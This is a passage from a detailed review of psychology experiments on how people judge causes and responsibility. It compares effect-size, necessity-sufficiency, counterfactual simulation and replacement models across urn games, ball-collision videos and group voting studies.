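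They suggest that people may not calculate pivotality or criticality. If imagined situations stay close to the facts, a contribution that actually made the difference will correlate strongly with the outcome. If they also reflect what usually happens, a contribution that generally makes the difference will correlate strongly too. The improvement in fit is too small to show whether this suggestion is right.

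Quillien and Lucas then designed games for which the models make different predictions. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three colored balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is colored, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four colored balls and so would have won without any one of them. Each draw's necessity is therefore 0, which reduces its necessity-sufficiency score to its probability multiplied by its sufficiency. That score is higher for the likely draws. But a colored ball from an urn with few of them raises the chance of winning from 8 to 83 percent, while one from an urn with many raises it only from 1 to 17 percent. The effect size model therefore favors the unlikely draws, and so did the 37 participants, who gave them an average of 6.45 out of 9, against 5.35 for the likely ones.

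Participants do not always rate the rarest event as the main cause. In another game, the player drew from three urns, with a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of drawing a colored ball, and needed at least two colored balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, participants gave the highest rating to the 50 percent urn (6.52), followed by the 5 percent urn (5.52) and the 95 percent urn (5.12). In many imagined rounds, the player misses on the 5 percent urn and succeeds on the 95 percent urn, so the 50 percent urn decides the game. The necessity-sufficiency model wrongly predicted that the 95 percent urn would be rated the main cause.

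In a companion experiment, Quillien and Lucas changed only the draws, so that the player missed on the 95 percent urn and won with the other two. Participants now rated the 5 percent urn above the 50 percent urn, 7.65 to 6.36. The rules and probabilities were the same, so a model that samples only from the usual frequencies cannot explain the reversal. It makes sense if people keep the actual miss in the alternatives they imagine, because the player then needs both remaining balls and the rarer one becomes the main obstacle.

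The necessity-sufficiency model did better in a game with colored balls. The player needed at least one orange ball and one purple ball to win. One urn gave an orange ball 95 percent of the time, and two others gave a purple ball 90 and 5 percent of the time. When all three draws succeeded, participants rated the orange ball highest. The player would still have won without one of the purple balls, but not without the orange ball. When the 90 percent urn failed, participants rated the purple ball from the 5 percent urn highest. Both models predicted these rankings, but the necessity-sufficiency model also predicted how ratings compared between the two cases.

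The last test was a pinball game. A top flipper sends a ball left or right, and a second flipper then sends it either into a bucket or off the screen. The player always wins. Quillien and Lucas varied the position of the flipper on the other side, which the ball never reaches. When that flipper pointed away from its bucket, the 357 participants rated the top flipper 7.11 on average as the cause of the win. When it pointed towards the bucket, so that the player would probably have won either way, the average was 4.95. The untouched flipper's usual tendency to point towards its bucket also affected the ratings, but changed the average by only 0.19 points. The necessity-sufficiency model correctly predicted the effect of the flipper's position but not that of its usual tendency.

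The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings. In the last column, the effect size model samples from the usual frequencies alone.

| Game | Effect size | Necessity-sufficiency | Effect size, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colored balls needed | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| One ball of each color needed | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Pinball | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Each correlation rests on only five or eight averages, so the differences between the two main models are less certain than they look. Sampling from frequencies alone fails much more clearly. Quillien and Lucas also tested two other ways of staying close to the actual situation. In one, people either copy the whole situation or ignore it entirely. In the other, they consider only the situations most similar to it. Neither reproduced the ratings, so how people mix fact and frequency seems to matter too.

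Stories without stated probabilities are a weaker test of the models. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues used a story in which Mike knocks over a bottle in a bar, Jack reaches out to catch it and Peter pushes Jack away. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually rate someone in Mike's position as much more of a cause. Some philosophers take this as evidence that causes must transfer force. Both formal models predict that Peter's push will seem more important if Jack was likely to catch the bottle. When Jack was a skilled juggler, participants rated Mike 0.69 and Peter 0.60. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, they rated Mike 0.80 and Peter 0.53.

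Both models explained about 36 percent of the variation in these ratings, but with very different sampling probabilities, which O'Neill and colleagues estimated from the ratings. People would have to imagine Mike's knock 40 percent of the time under the necessity-sufficiency model and 89 percent of the time under the effect size model. A follow-up with five new stories and about 2,000 people found the predicted shift again, though its size and starting point varied a lot between stories.

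### Pairs of causes

In all these experiments, participants judged one contribution at a time. A supervisor might instead conclude that the tank overflowed because Ann *and* Ben opened their valves. In their 2026 paper *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas propose that people judge such a pair as a single candidate cause. Both models can represent this by treating "both valves are open" as one event.

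With the wide drain, this event occurs exactly when the tank overflows, so both models give the pair a score of 1. With the narrow drain, the pair scores 0.10 in the effect size model and 0.18 in the necessity-sufficiency model, far below Ben alone. The models therefore favor the pair under AND. Halpern's revised definition does the reverse, but it determines only what counts as a cause.

In an experiment by Konuk and colleagues, participants did not seem to judge a pair of causes by averaging their opinions of its members. The experiment used the three urns whose chances were 5, 50 and 95 percent, and the player again drew three balls and needed two colored ones. The 356 participants rated the 5 and 95 percent urns about equally when they judged each urn alone. Averaging would therefore give about the same rating to either of these urns paired with the 50 percent urn, but participants clearly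 preferred the pair of 50 and 95 percent, which is the most common way to win. Across the three pairs, ratings correlated at 0.83 with the effect size model, 0.80 with the necessity-sufficiency model and −0.65 with the averages of the single ratings.

Participants also rated pairs higher than single draws overall, which neither model predicted. Pairs may have seemed better because they described more of what happened. A second experiment, with 311 participants, showed that this preference has limits. It used four urns, two for each of two colors, and the player won by drawing two balls of the same color. In one round, the player drew both balls of one color and only one of the other. Participants almost unanimously chose the matching pair as the cause, and adding the useless third ball to an explanation lowered its rating.

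In another round, all four draws succeeded, so each matching pair was enough to win. Participants rated matching pairs 7.02 on average and mixed pairs, with one ball of each color, 4.90. Counterfactual dependence alone does not explain such a large gap. The effect size model rated one mixed pair above a matching pair because the mixed pair combined a fairly likely ball of one color with an unlikely ball of the other, whose partner was very likely to be drawn anyway. Participants seem to have treated the two ways of winning as separate routes and disliked explanations that combined one ball from each.

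Both models failed badly when the player lost. When all four draws missed, the models' predictions correlated with participants' ratings at about −0.4. The player loses by missing at least one ball of each color, so any further misses are redundant. Yet participants rated sets of three misses above pairs, and no longer distinguished mixed-color pairs from same-color pairs. They also gave more weight to the less likely misses, whereas the models predicted the reverse.

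Konuk and colleagues propose a repair based on language. "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, although "the boys did their homework" is false if even one boy didn't. Participants may similarly have judged losses as if losing required all four draws to miss, even though they knew the actual rule. When Konuk and colleagues applied this stricter condition in the models some of the time, the correlations rose to 0.82 for the effect size model and 0.87 for the necessity-sufficiency model. They added the repair after seeing the results and estimated its strength from the same ratings, so it still needs an independent test.

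The value of s is also unsettled. For the effect size model, the best value was 0.73 across the later games in Quillien and Lucas's paper, but 0.89 in the first experiment on pairs and 0.21 in the second. If s measured a fixed habit of imagination, it should not vary so much between similar urn games. People may stay closer to the facts in some settings than in others, or s may be making up for other errors in the model.

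### How people might do the sampling

The rule with s describes which situations people imagine, but not how they come to imagine them. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people start from what happened and change things one step at a time. Each step depends on the previous one and follows the usual probabilities. With unlimited steps, the situations people imagine would depend only on those probabilities. On this account, they stay close to what happened because people have limited time and attention and stop early.

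Their *Exogenous Sampler* applies the steps to background factors outside the main chain of events. Suppose cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector. The background factors include whether there was a draft to carry the smoke away and whether a roommate was smoking. The model first infers which of these factors were probably present, then changes them. A rival model, the *Counterfactual Mutation Sampler*, directly changes the visible events, such as the bacon cooking and the alarm going off.

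Rehder and colleagues tested both samplers on a more complex system than the urn games. They taught 47 undergraduates about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C usually causes D, but each effect can also occur for other reasons. Participants estimated the probability of one hormone from the presence or absence of others. They then saw particular mice, judged what would have been likely if a hormone had been different, and rated to what extent one hormone was the reason for D's presence or absence. Every model calculated its ratings of causes from correlation, so the experiment compares ways of sampling but does not test the necessity-sufficiency model.

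| Sampling account | Average correlation with a participant's judgments | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stability s | 0.676 | 39.6% |
| Exogenous Sampler | 0.675 | 29.2% |
| Counterfactual Mutation Sampler | 0.612 | 10.4% |
| Usual probabilities alone | 0.566 | 20.8% |

The Exogenous Sampler fits as well as the rule with s, and the two are hard to tell apart because taking fewer steps has much the same effect as raising s. The sampler has the advantage of making further predictions, such as that people under time pressure should take fewer steps and stay closer to what happened. Rehder and colleagues did not test this prediction. About a fifth of participants hardly distinguished between what would have happened to a particular mouse and what happens to mice in general.

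Every model failed to predict some judgments. When a mouse had all four hormones, participants gave A, which affects D only through B, more credit for D than even the two best models predicted. When a mouse had only B, they put less weight on the absence of C as the reason for the absence of D than these models predicted. For mice that lacked B, they also judged that D would have been less likely without C than the models predicted. In the models, B could have appeared in the imagined situation, but participants seem to have assumed that it would still be absent. The two best models' predictions had correlations of about 0.95 with the average ratings of causes, but the correlation was only 0.73 for individual participants.

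## Simulating what would have happened

The urn games have stated rules, so participants know what would have happened if a draw had gone differently. Someone who watches one billiard ball knock another through a gate has to judge what would have happened without the collision from their sense of how balls move. Collisions also have a visible physical link between cause and effect, which the urn games lack. Psychologists have used collisions to test whether people judge causes by that link or by what would have happened without the cause.

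### Force and difference-making

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes one event a cause of another. According to *process theories*, one event causes another if a continuous physical process connects them and carries something, such as energy or momentum, from the first to the second. According to *dependence theories*, a cause makes a difference to its effect, and the but-for test is the simplest version. Woodward (2007) notes that process theorists often deny any close connection between causing something and making a difference to it.

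Overdetermination and preemption both favor process theories over the but-for test, which identifies no cause in either case. With the narrow drain, water runs from each open valve to the floor, so a process theorist counts both Ann and Ben as causes. In the preemption case, only Suzy's throw transfers force to the bottle, so a process theorist counts only her throw as a cause.

Dependence theories better explain cases in which a cause transfers nothing. A worker who fails to shut a valve exerts no force on the water, but the floor would have stayed dry if the worker had shut it. *Double prevention*, in which one event stops another that would have prevented the outcome, is also hard to explain as a transfer. When Peter pushed Jack away before Jack could catch the falling bottle, for instance, no force passed from Peter to the bottle.

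The best-known process theory in psychology is Wolff's force dynamics model. Suppose a fan blows a toy boat off course and into a cone in the water. In Wolff's model, the fan *caused* the boat to hit the cone because the fan's force opposed the boat's own direction. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fan blew from behind, the fan only *enabled* the boat to hit it. Each word corresponds to an arrangement of forces, so nobody has to imagine what the boat would have done without the fan. A later version deals with omissions by adding "virtual forces", which are forces that would have existed if something had been different.

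Early experiments supported both sides. In 1982, Shultz tested children and adults from different cultures and concluded that their judgments fit process theories better, as described in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021). Participants cared a lot about a plausible mechanism and little about evidence of dependence, such as the timing of events.

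Chang reached the opposite result in 2009 with a toy train that knocks down a house of cards. In some versions an agent pushes the train, which physically connects the action to the collapse. In others the train is already moving, and the agent opens a gate that would have stopped it. Sometimes a second train approaches from the other side, so the cards would have fallen anyway. Participants gave the agent's action significantly higher causal ratings when the cards would otherwise have stayed up. Whether the agent pushed the train or opened the gate made no difference to the ratings.

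### Removing a ball and rerunning the scene

Gerstenberg, Goodman, Lagnado and Tenenbaum developed the *counterfactual simulation model* to explain both kinds of result. It assumes that people understand physics through something like a physics engine, the software that moves objects realistically in a video game. Suppose ball A strikes ball B, which then misses a gate. The model tests whether A prevented B from going through by removing A and running the scene again.

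People can't be certain where B would have gone, so the model adds a small random change to B's direction at every time step after the collision. In one clip, B went through the gate in 572 of 1,000 reruns, which gives a probability of about 0.57 that A made the difference. The randomness represents uncertainty about the physics, whereas the effect size model samples events according to how often they usually happen.

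Removing a ball is only one of the changes people might imagine. The model has four tests of a candidate cause C, and each measures a different aspect of causation:

whether(C) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove C)

how(C) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | S, nudge C)

sufficient(C) = whether(C), after removing all the other candidates

robust(C) = whether(C), after nudging all the other candidates

Here S is everything that happened in the clip. The broad outcome e is whether the target ball went through the gate, and e′ is whether it did in the rerun. Δe is the outcome in fine detail, including exactly where and when it happened.

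*Whether-causation* is the but-for test with a probability as its result. For *how-causation*, the model shifts the candidate's starting position very slightly and checks whether anything about the outcome changes, even its timing. The answer is yes or no, and it is yes when force reached the target, either directly or through a chain of collisions. The test therefore captures the transfer of force that process theorists care about while still using counterfactuals. David Lewis proposed a similar theory in 2000, in which something is a cause if altering it would have altered the effect.

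*Sufficient-causation* means that the outcome would have depended on the candidate if no other candidate had been there. *Robust-causation* means that the outcome would still have depended on the candidate if the others had been slightly different. For example, a golfer's putt was a robust cause of the ball going in if the ball would still have gone in with a slightly different wind.

To predict a rating, the model first finds the probability that removing the candidate would have changed the outcome in any detail, which Gerstenberg and colleagues call *difference-making*. It then combines the four aspects:

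responsibility = α + difference-making × (β₁ × whether + β₂ × how + β₃ × sufficient + β₄ × robust)

The constant α and the weights β are estimated from the ratings. The theory predicts that each aspect should raise the rating, but not by how much.

By these tests, Ann's open valve was a whether-cause of the overflow only with the wide drain and a sufficient cause only with the narrow one. It was a how-cause in both floods, since opening it slightly less would have changed when the tank overflowed.

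### The same collision with a different alternative

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A. Another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The more certain the first group was that A had made the difference, the higher the second group's causal ratings, with a correlation of 0.96 between the averages. But the collisions differed from clip to clip, so participants could have been responding to some feature of the collisions themselves.

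The next experiment ruled this out by using pairs of clips with identical ball movements. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick stands either on the path B would otherwise have taken or out of the way, and B never touches it. In another pair, A knocks B away before it reaches a teleporter that would have sent it through the gate if switched on. A red cross marks the teleporter when it is off.

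Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments*, report how far participants thought that A had prevented B from going through in pairs like these:

| What lay on B's original path | Would B have gone through without A? | Average "prevented" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | no | 9 |
| Brick out of the way | yes | 89 |
| Teleporter off | no | 19 |
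| Teleporter on | yes | 74 |

The 2021 experiment had 82 participants and also included pairs in which B went through the gate. Participants thought A had caused this if a brick would have blocked B's original path, but much less so if B would have gone through anyway. It made little or no difference whether B rolled through the middle of the gate or barely squeezed in.

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *From counterfactual simulation to causal judgment*, call theories *actualist* if they explain causation only by what actually happened. The forces between the balls were the same in both clips of each pair, so an actualist theory based on those forces has to treat the clips alike. A defender of Wolff's model could reply that the brick changes B's *tendency* to reach the gate, and that the model takes this tendency into account. But if the tendency depends on a brick that B never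 touches, it is hard to distinguish from where B would have gone without A.

Participants answered both causal and counterfactual questions, and the order had a small effect. Those who judged causes first gave A somewhat higher ratings when B would have gone through the gate anyway. They may have been less sure what would have happened without A, because only the counterfactual questions came with feedback that showed it. They may also have given more weight to the visible push. If so, asking people to imagine an alternative makes their causal judgments depend more on it.

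### Where people look

Eye movements provide evidence about whether people imagine alternatives without being asked to. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues showed 18 clips of colliding balls to three groups of ten people. One group judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so, and their instructions did not mention what might have happened. A second group judged whether B would have gone through without A. The third judged only whether B had gone through the middle of the gate or completely missed it.

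Before the collision, 23 percent of the quick eye movements in the causal group landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 22 percent in the counterfactual group and 6 percent in the group that judged only the outcome. The same difference between groups appeared in a second analysis, which followed people's gaze until B reached the gate or a wall. People in the causal group looked along the imaginary path more often when it was unclear whether B would have gone through the gate. The more often they looked there, the better the counterfactual simulation model predicted their ratings (r = 0.79), though this correlation is based on only ten people.

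The jumps in the first analysis came before the collision, so they show people predicting where B will go if nothing hits it, not yet thinking about how the past could have been different. Participants watched each clip twice before answering, so some may already have known that a collision was coming. The third group saw the same clips but rarely made these predictions, which suggests that people make them because they need them to answer the causal question.

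### Two candidates and one target

With one candidate, the model reduces to the but-for test with uncertainty added. Gerstenberg and colleagues' second experiment used clips with two candidates, balls A and B, and a target, ball E. The 41 participants rated how responsible each candidate was for E going through the gate or missing it, using two independent sliders from 0 to 100. The ratings were very similar in a replication that asked about causing and preventing instead of responsibility.

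The 32 clips cover every combination of what happened and what would have happened without A, without B or without both. Four reproduce the standard philosophical cases. In the joint causation clip, A and B strike E at the same moment, and E goes through the gate only because both hit it. In the overdetermination clip, they also strike E together, but either alone would have been enough. In the preemption clip, A knocks E through the gate just before B would have. In the double prevention clip, E rolls through the gate untouched because B knocks A out of the way before A can hit it.

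The table gives the model's values for each candidate, the rating it predicts without robust-causation, and the average rating that participants gave.

| Clip | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | A | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 66 | 76 |
| | B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 | 66 | 75 |
| Overdetermination | A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 | 76 |
| | B | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 68 | 76 |
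| Preemption | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 92 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Double prevention | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 39 |

The estimated weights were about 29 for whether-causation, 25 for how-causation and 32 for sufficient-causation, with a constant of 11. For ball A in the overdetermination clip, where difference-making is 1, this gives 11 + 0.01 × 29 + 1 × 25 + 0.99 × 32 ≈ 68.

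Participants gave almost identical ratings for joint causation and overdetermination, and the model can explain this only if it includes sufficiency. With whether-causation alone, it predicts ratings of about 69 for joint causation and 31 for overdetermination. Adding how-causation changes these to about 72 and 46. A gap remains because both balls affect how E moves in each clip, but each ball is necessary only in joint causation. Including sufficiency offsets this difference, because each ball is sufficient only in overdetermination.

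These ratings differ from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 for each ball in joint causation and 1/2 in overdetermination. If people judge the tank as they judged the balls, Ann's rating will be about the same with either drain. The experiments on criticality suggested that it would be higher with the narrow drain. But in those experiments the team wanted a particular result, whereas a ball going through a gate is neither good nor bad, so people may have no reason to consider which ball the outcome depended on.

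How-causation explains the low rating for ball B in double prevention. E would probably have missed the gate without B, but B never affected E's motion. The average rating was 39, but some participants rated B close to zero, as a process theorist would, and others rated it highly, as a dependence theorist would. Across all the clips, Gerstenberg and colleagues found one group whose ratings depended mostly on how-causation and another whose ratings depended more on whether-causation and sufficiency. Some participants may also have doubted that A would have knocked E off course.

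Chang's results are hard to reconcile with these ratings. The agent who opens a gate for the train removes an obstacle, much as ball B does, but Chang's participants treated this the same as pushing the train. Intention may explain the difference. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), a review that extends the model to people who help or hinder one another, cites evidence that people are more likely to call someone a cause in double prevention if that person acted deliberately. Intention doesn't explain why overdetermination lowered ratings for the agent but not for the balls. The model could fit both results with different weights, but it has no rule for when the weights should change.

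Across all the clips, predictions from whether-causation alone correlated at 0.61 with the average ratings. Adding how-causation raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding sufficiency as well raised it to 0.87. The version with all three aspects was also the best fit for 39 of the 41 participants. The experiment could not test robust-causation separately, because robust-causation and whether-causation were almost perfectly correlated in these clips.

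Gerstenberg and colleagues also tested a rival model that predicts ratings from ten features of what actually happened, such as each ball's speed and whether it touched E. It did worse, with a correlation of 0.77, despite having more adjustable weights. Its most important feature by far was whether a candidate had transferred force to E, which in these clips is the same as how-causation. Much of the rival's accuracy is therefore evidence for how-causation, which is one part of the counterfactual simulation model. The remaining question between the two models is whether people's judgments depend on anything beyond how-causation.

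### The trouble with preemption

Philosophers disagree about preemption, but almost all the participants gave ball A close to the highest rating and ball B a zero. The model correctly gives B a low rating, because removing B would not have changed the outcome in any way. But it underestimates A's rating, predicting 75 when the average was 92. The rival model, which ignores what would have happened otherwise, came slightly closer with 80.

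The model gives A a lower rating because B would have knocked E through the gate anyway, so A was probably not a whether-cause. But A was not a whether-cause in the overdetermination clip either, and its values on the other two aspects were almost the same in both clips. The three aspects therefore cannot explain why participants rated A 16 points higher in the preemption clip. People may notice that A knocked E through the gate alone in the preemption clip and together with B in the overdetermination clip.

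Robustness once looked like a possible explanation. *How, whether, why*, a 2015 report of the same experiment by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, counted a cause as robust if the outcome would still have happened after a nudge to the other candidates. Ball A easily passes this test, because it knocks E through the gate wherever B is. But adding robustness did not significantly improve the model's overall fit. The 2021 definition is stricter, because the outcome must still *depend* on the candidate after the nudge. Ball A usually fails this stricter test, because B would still have knocked E through without A.

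The 2015 definition of sufficiency had a similar problem because it required only that the outcome would still have happened without the other candidates. In double prevention, E rolls through the gate by itself when A is absent, so B counted as sufficient even though it would have had no effect. The 2021 definition avoids this by requiring B to make a difference when A is absent.

Another solution is to suppose that people leave out the preempted ball, B, when they imagine the scene. Without B, ball A is a whether-cause and should get a very high rating. But the brick also made no difference to what actually happened, and participants clearly took it into account. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people might ignore only objects that would have *produced* the outcome, such as B, and keep those that would have *prevented* it, such as the brick. This resembles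 Halpern's solution to the case of Suzy and Billy, which holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

Preemption is also a problem for an account of causal words based on the model. On this account, a candidate "enabled" an outcome if it was a whether-cause, "affected" it if it was a whether-cause or a how-cause, and "caused" it if it was both. Applied strictly, the account implies that ball A in the preemption clip only "affected" E's going through the gate. Gerstenberg's 2024 review still lists cases like this as a challenge for future work.

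### Scenes with up to twelve balls

Imagining a scene without one ball is fairly easy when only one or two others remain. *Causal judgments in complex situations* (Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg, 2026) examined what happens as scenes become more crowded. It used 20 videos, four each with 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 balls. In every video, ball B went through a gate. Three groups of 50 people each answered a different question about ball A: whether B would have gone through without it, whether it had influenced how B went through, and whether it had caused B to go through.

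Lu and colleagues measured certainty by how far each answer was from the middle of the scale, with 0 for completely unsure and 100 for certain. Average certainty fell from 89.8 in the 2-ball videos to 62.1 in the 12-ball videos for the whether question, and from 86.8 to 78.2 for the how question. They then used the average answers to both questions to predict the causal ratings. How-judgments had a weight of 0.72 and whether-judgments 0.19.

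| Judgments used to predict the causal ratings | Correlation with average ratings | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| How only | 0.935 | 58% |
| Whether only | 0.81 | 24% |
| Both | 0.941 | 18% |

The model combining the two aspects gave the best predictions overall, but it was the best model for fewer than one in five participants. Participants whose ratings depended strongly on one aspect usually gave little weight to the other. Average ratings that appear to combine the two may therefore come largely from people who each rely on one. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, nearly every participant's ratings reflected several aspects.

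How-causation may have mattered more because it is easier to judge. People only have to notice whether A hit B or started a chain of collisions that reached it. To judge whether-causation, they have to imagine several balls taking new paths, and small early errors can lead to large ones later. Someone watching a dozen valves feed one tank could likewise see that Ann's water reached the floor but not know whether the floor would have stayed dry without it.

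As the number of balls increased, people's how-judgments stayed close to the correct answers, but their whether-judgments matched the model's simulations less closely. In the most crowded scenes, the two judgments became almost perfectly correlated, even though the model's whether- and how-values were not. Lu and colleagues suggest that people had stopped simulating alternatives and were answering both questions by following the collisions. This would be a sensible shortcut, because whether- and how-causation usually go together. Their correlation was 0.69 in a large set of randomly generated videos, and Lu and colleagues had chosen videos in which it was lower.

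The evidence for a change of strategy is still weak. How-judgments already had more weight than whether-judgments in the simplest scenes, and both kinds of judgment lost weight as the number of balls grew. Certainty did not fall reliably faster for the whether question than for the how question. With only four videos at each level, Lu and colleagues had to combine neighboring levels to look for trends, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. Scenes with more balls also tend to have more collisions, longer chains and more backup causes, any of which might have changed the judgments. Lu and colleagues propose testing next whether people give more weight to whichever aspect they feel surer about.

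## Replaceability, influence on others, and effort

When the counterfactual simulation model removes a ball from a scene, it leaves the ball's place empty, but an absent worker may be replaced. If Ann had called in sick, the supervisor might have sent someone else to open her valve. People also influence each other and choose how hard to try, so their responsibility for a joint result may depend on factors that don't apply to balls and urns.

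### Someone else could have done it

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that people hold a contributor less responsible if someone else could easily have taken over. Their *counterfactual replacement model* imagines that the contributor did not help and then works out whether anyone would have stepped in. If there are n possible replacements, and pᵢ is the probability that replacement i would have been available, then

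replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With three possible replacements, replaceability is 0.58 if each is available 25 percent of the time and 0.98 if each is available 75 percent of the time. The model predicts lower responsibility as replaceability rises.

In their experiments, a village builds ships, and each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. Participants saw who had helped build a ship and who else in the village practiced the same trades. They then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. Other participants judged gears in a machine that needed one gear of each color. Since every contribution was necessary, anyone who considered only what actually happened would give all the helpers the same rating.

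| What varied | Correlation with average ratings (craftspeople, gears) | Participants the model fitted best (out of 50 and 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements | 0.99, 0.96 | 32, 37 |
| Their number and availability | 0.91, 0.92 | 26, 21 |
| Their number and availability, and the helper's own availability | 0.92, 0.98 | 30, 37 |

When only the number of replacements varied, ratings fell most between having none and having one. The fitted model implies a rating of about 88 for an irreplaceable craftsperson and 60 for a completely replaceable one. But the degree of responsibility also predicts a decline that levels off, because every replacement has to be unavailable before the craftsperson becomes pivotal. The pattern could also arise if participants divided responsibility among everyone in the trade.

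The next experiment separated these explanations by showing participants how busy each replacement was. Craftspeople got an average rating of 63.3 when all four replacements were probably free and 69.5 when all four were probably busy. Both cases have the same number of replacements and require the same number of changes to make the craftsperson pivotal, so only the likelihood of finding a replacement can explain the difference. The effect is small, though, and a model that ignores replacements fit about a third of the participants best.

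The last experiment also varied how busy the actual craftspeople had been and how sturdy the actual gears were. An older theory, *counterfactual potency*, multiplies the likelihood that the contributor would not have acted by the likelihood that the outcome would then have been different. It implies that a killer who never wavered is less responsible than one who nearly backed out, because it is harder to imagine the determined killer not acting. Contrary to this theory, participants held sturdy gears much more responsible than brittle ones, and craftspeople with time to spare slightly more responsible than busy ones, though the effect for craftspeople could have been zero.

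These ratings are also hard to reconcile with abnormal inflation. The ship needed every helper, and it is more normal for a person with free time to help, so we would expect that person to get a lower rating. In their comments, some participants assumed that a busy carpenter had put less effort into the ship, or that a sturdy gear would keep the machine running longer, which may explain why the ratings didn't follow this pattern.

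*Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) corrects the original paper's statement that participants were randomly assigned to judge craftspeople or gears. In each experiment, the first 50 participants judged craftspeople and the other 50 judged gears. This error does not affect the main result, because every participant saw contributors with different numbers of replacements. Comparisons between craftspeople and gears are weaker, since the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

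The model does not explain judgments about preemption well. If Ben is certain to open his valve whenever Ann doesn't, her replaceability is 1, and the model predicts the lowest possible rating for her. But in the preemption clip, people gave ball A close to the highest rating, even though ball B was about to take its place. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people naturally think about replacements when there is a role to fill, as on a sports team. In other situations, people may imagine the same person acting differently.

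These experiments tested credit but not blame, because all the ships were built and all the machines worked. For harmful acts, the model supports the familiar excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will." Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Falk and Szech (2013) in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. This suggests that people use the excuse themselves, but it doesn't show that others accept it.

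### Influencing other contributors

Ann's action might also prompt Ben to act, whereas a replacement acts because she doesn't. Suppose Ben opens his valve only when he sees her open hers. Ann then passes the but-for test even with the narrow drain, because neither valve would have been open without her.

*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments on this kind of influence, with 50 participants each. In the first, five club members voted on proposals that needed three votes to pass. Sometimes one or two members could see another member's vote, and the member whose vote was visible either knew this or did not. Participants rated the responsibility of everyone who had voted for the successful proposal, from 0 to 10. The second experiment used a toy with five gears that worked if at least three spun. Some gears could make others spin, but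 did not always do so. In the third, mentors advised other members before a private vote.

| Experiment | Could influence others | Could be influenced | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 8.34 (aware), 7.90 (unaware) | 8.17 | 7.57 |
| Gears | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |
| Advised votes | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |

The size of the majority mattered far less than the degree of responsibility predicts. Each supporter's degree is 1 in a 3–2 vote, 1/2 with four votes in favor and 1/3 with five. If ratings followed the degree, they would fall by two-thirds from a 3–2 vote to a unanimous one. In the first experiment, each extra vote lowered them by only 0.07 points, or 0.14 over the whole range. The difference in ratings between independent voters and voters who knew that others could see their vote was more than five times as large. Each extra spinning gear lowered ratings by 0.37 points. In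 the advised votes, each extra vote again lowered ratings by 0.07, but the effect could have been zero.

The degrees just given are for members who vote independently, and a model that includes influence gives different values. If two members always copy a third, a change in the third member's vote changes three votes and defeats even a unanimous proposal, so that member is pivotal and has a degree of 1. Including influence doesn't change the values for groups in which everyone votes independently, where the degree still falls from 1 to 1/3 as the majority grows.

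Participants also seemed to give credit for influence that had no visible effect. Mentors whose advice nobody followed still got an average rating of 7.86, compared with 7.32 for independent voters. Their average rose to 8.47 when everyone they advised voted the same way. For gears that could turn others, the average rating rose from 7.30 when none of the others spun to 9.00 when all of them did. In the visible votes, the number of observers who voted the same way made no clear difference.

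Some of the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. When Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis and let the effects vary between participants, contributors who could influence others still got higher ratings than independent ones in all three experiments. But there was no longer a reliable difference between independent contributors and those who could be influenced, or between voters who knew that others could see their vote and those who didn't.

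### What a vote reveals about the voter

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues found a much larger effect of the vote count in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). They propose that people consider both what a vote contributed to the result and what it reveals about the voter's character. They measure the contribution by how important the vote seems and the inference about character by how surprising it seems:

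responsibility = α × surprise + β × importance

Importance rises with pivotality and falls with the number of votes for the winning side. Surprise is measured against the expectation that politicians follow their party but also consider the quality of the policy, which is inferred from the other votes. A Republican's vote for a Democratic policy is therefore surprising, and more so if every other Republican on the committee votes against it.

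In the first experiment, 40 people rated how surprising and how important individual votes were in 27 committee decisions. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average surprise ratings and 0.92 with the average importance ratings. Pivotality alone could not explain the importance ratings. Participants rated a lone vote for a policy that needed one vote about 22 points more important, out of 100, than one of five votes for a policy that needed all five, although both votes were pivotal. Criticality would predict a higher rating for the vote in the committee that needed all five, but the lone supporter was also voting against his party, which may have made his vote stand out.

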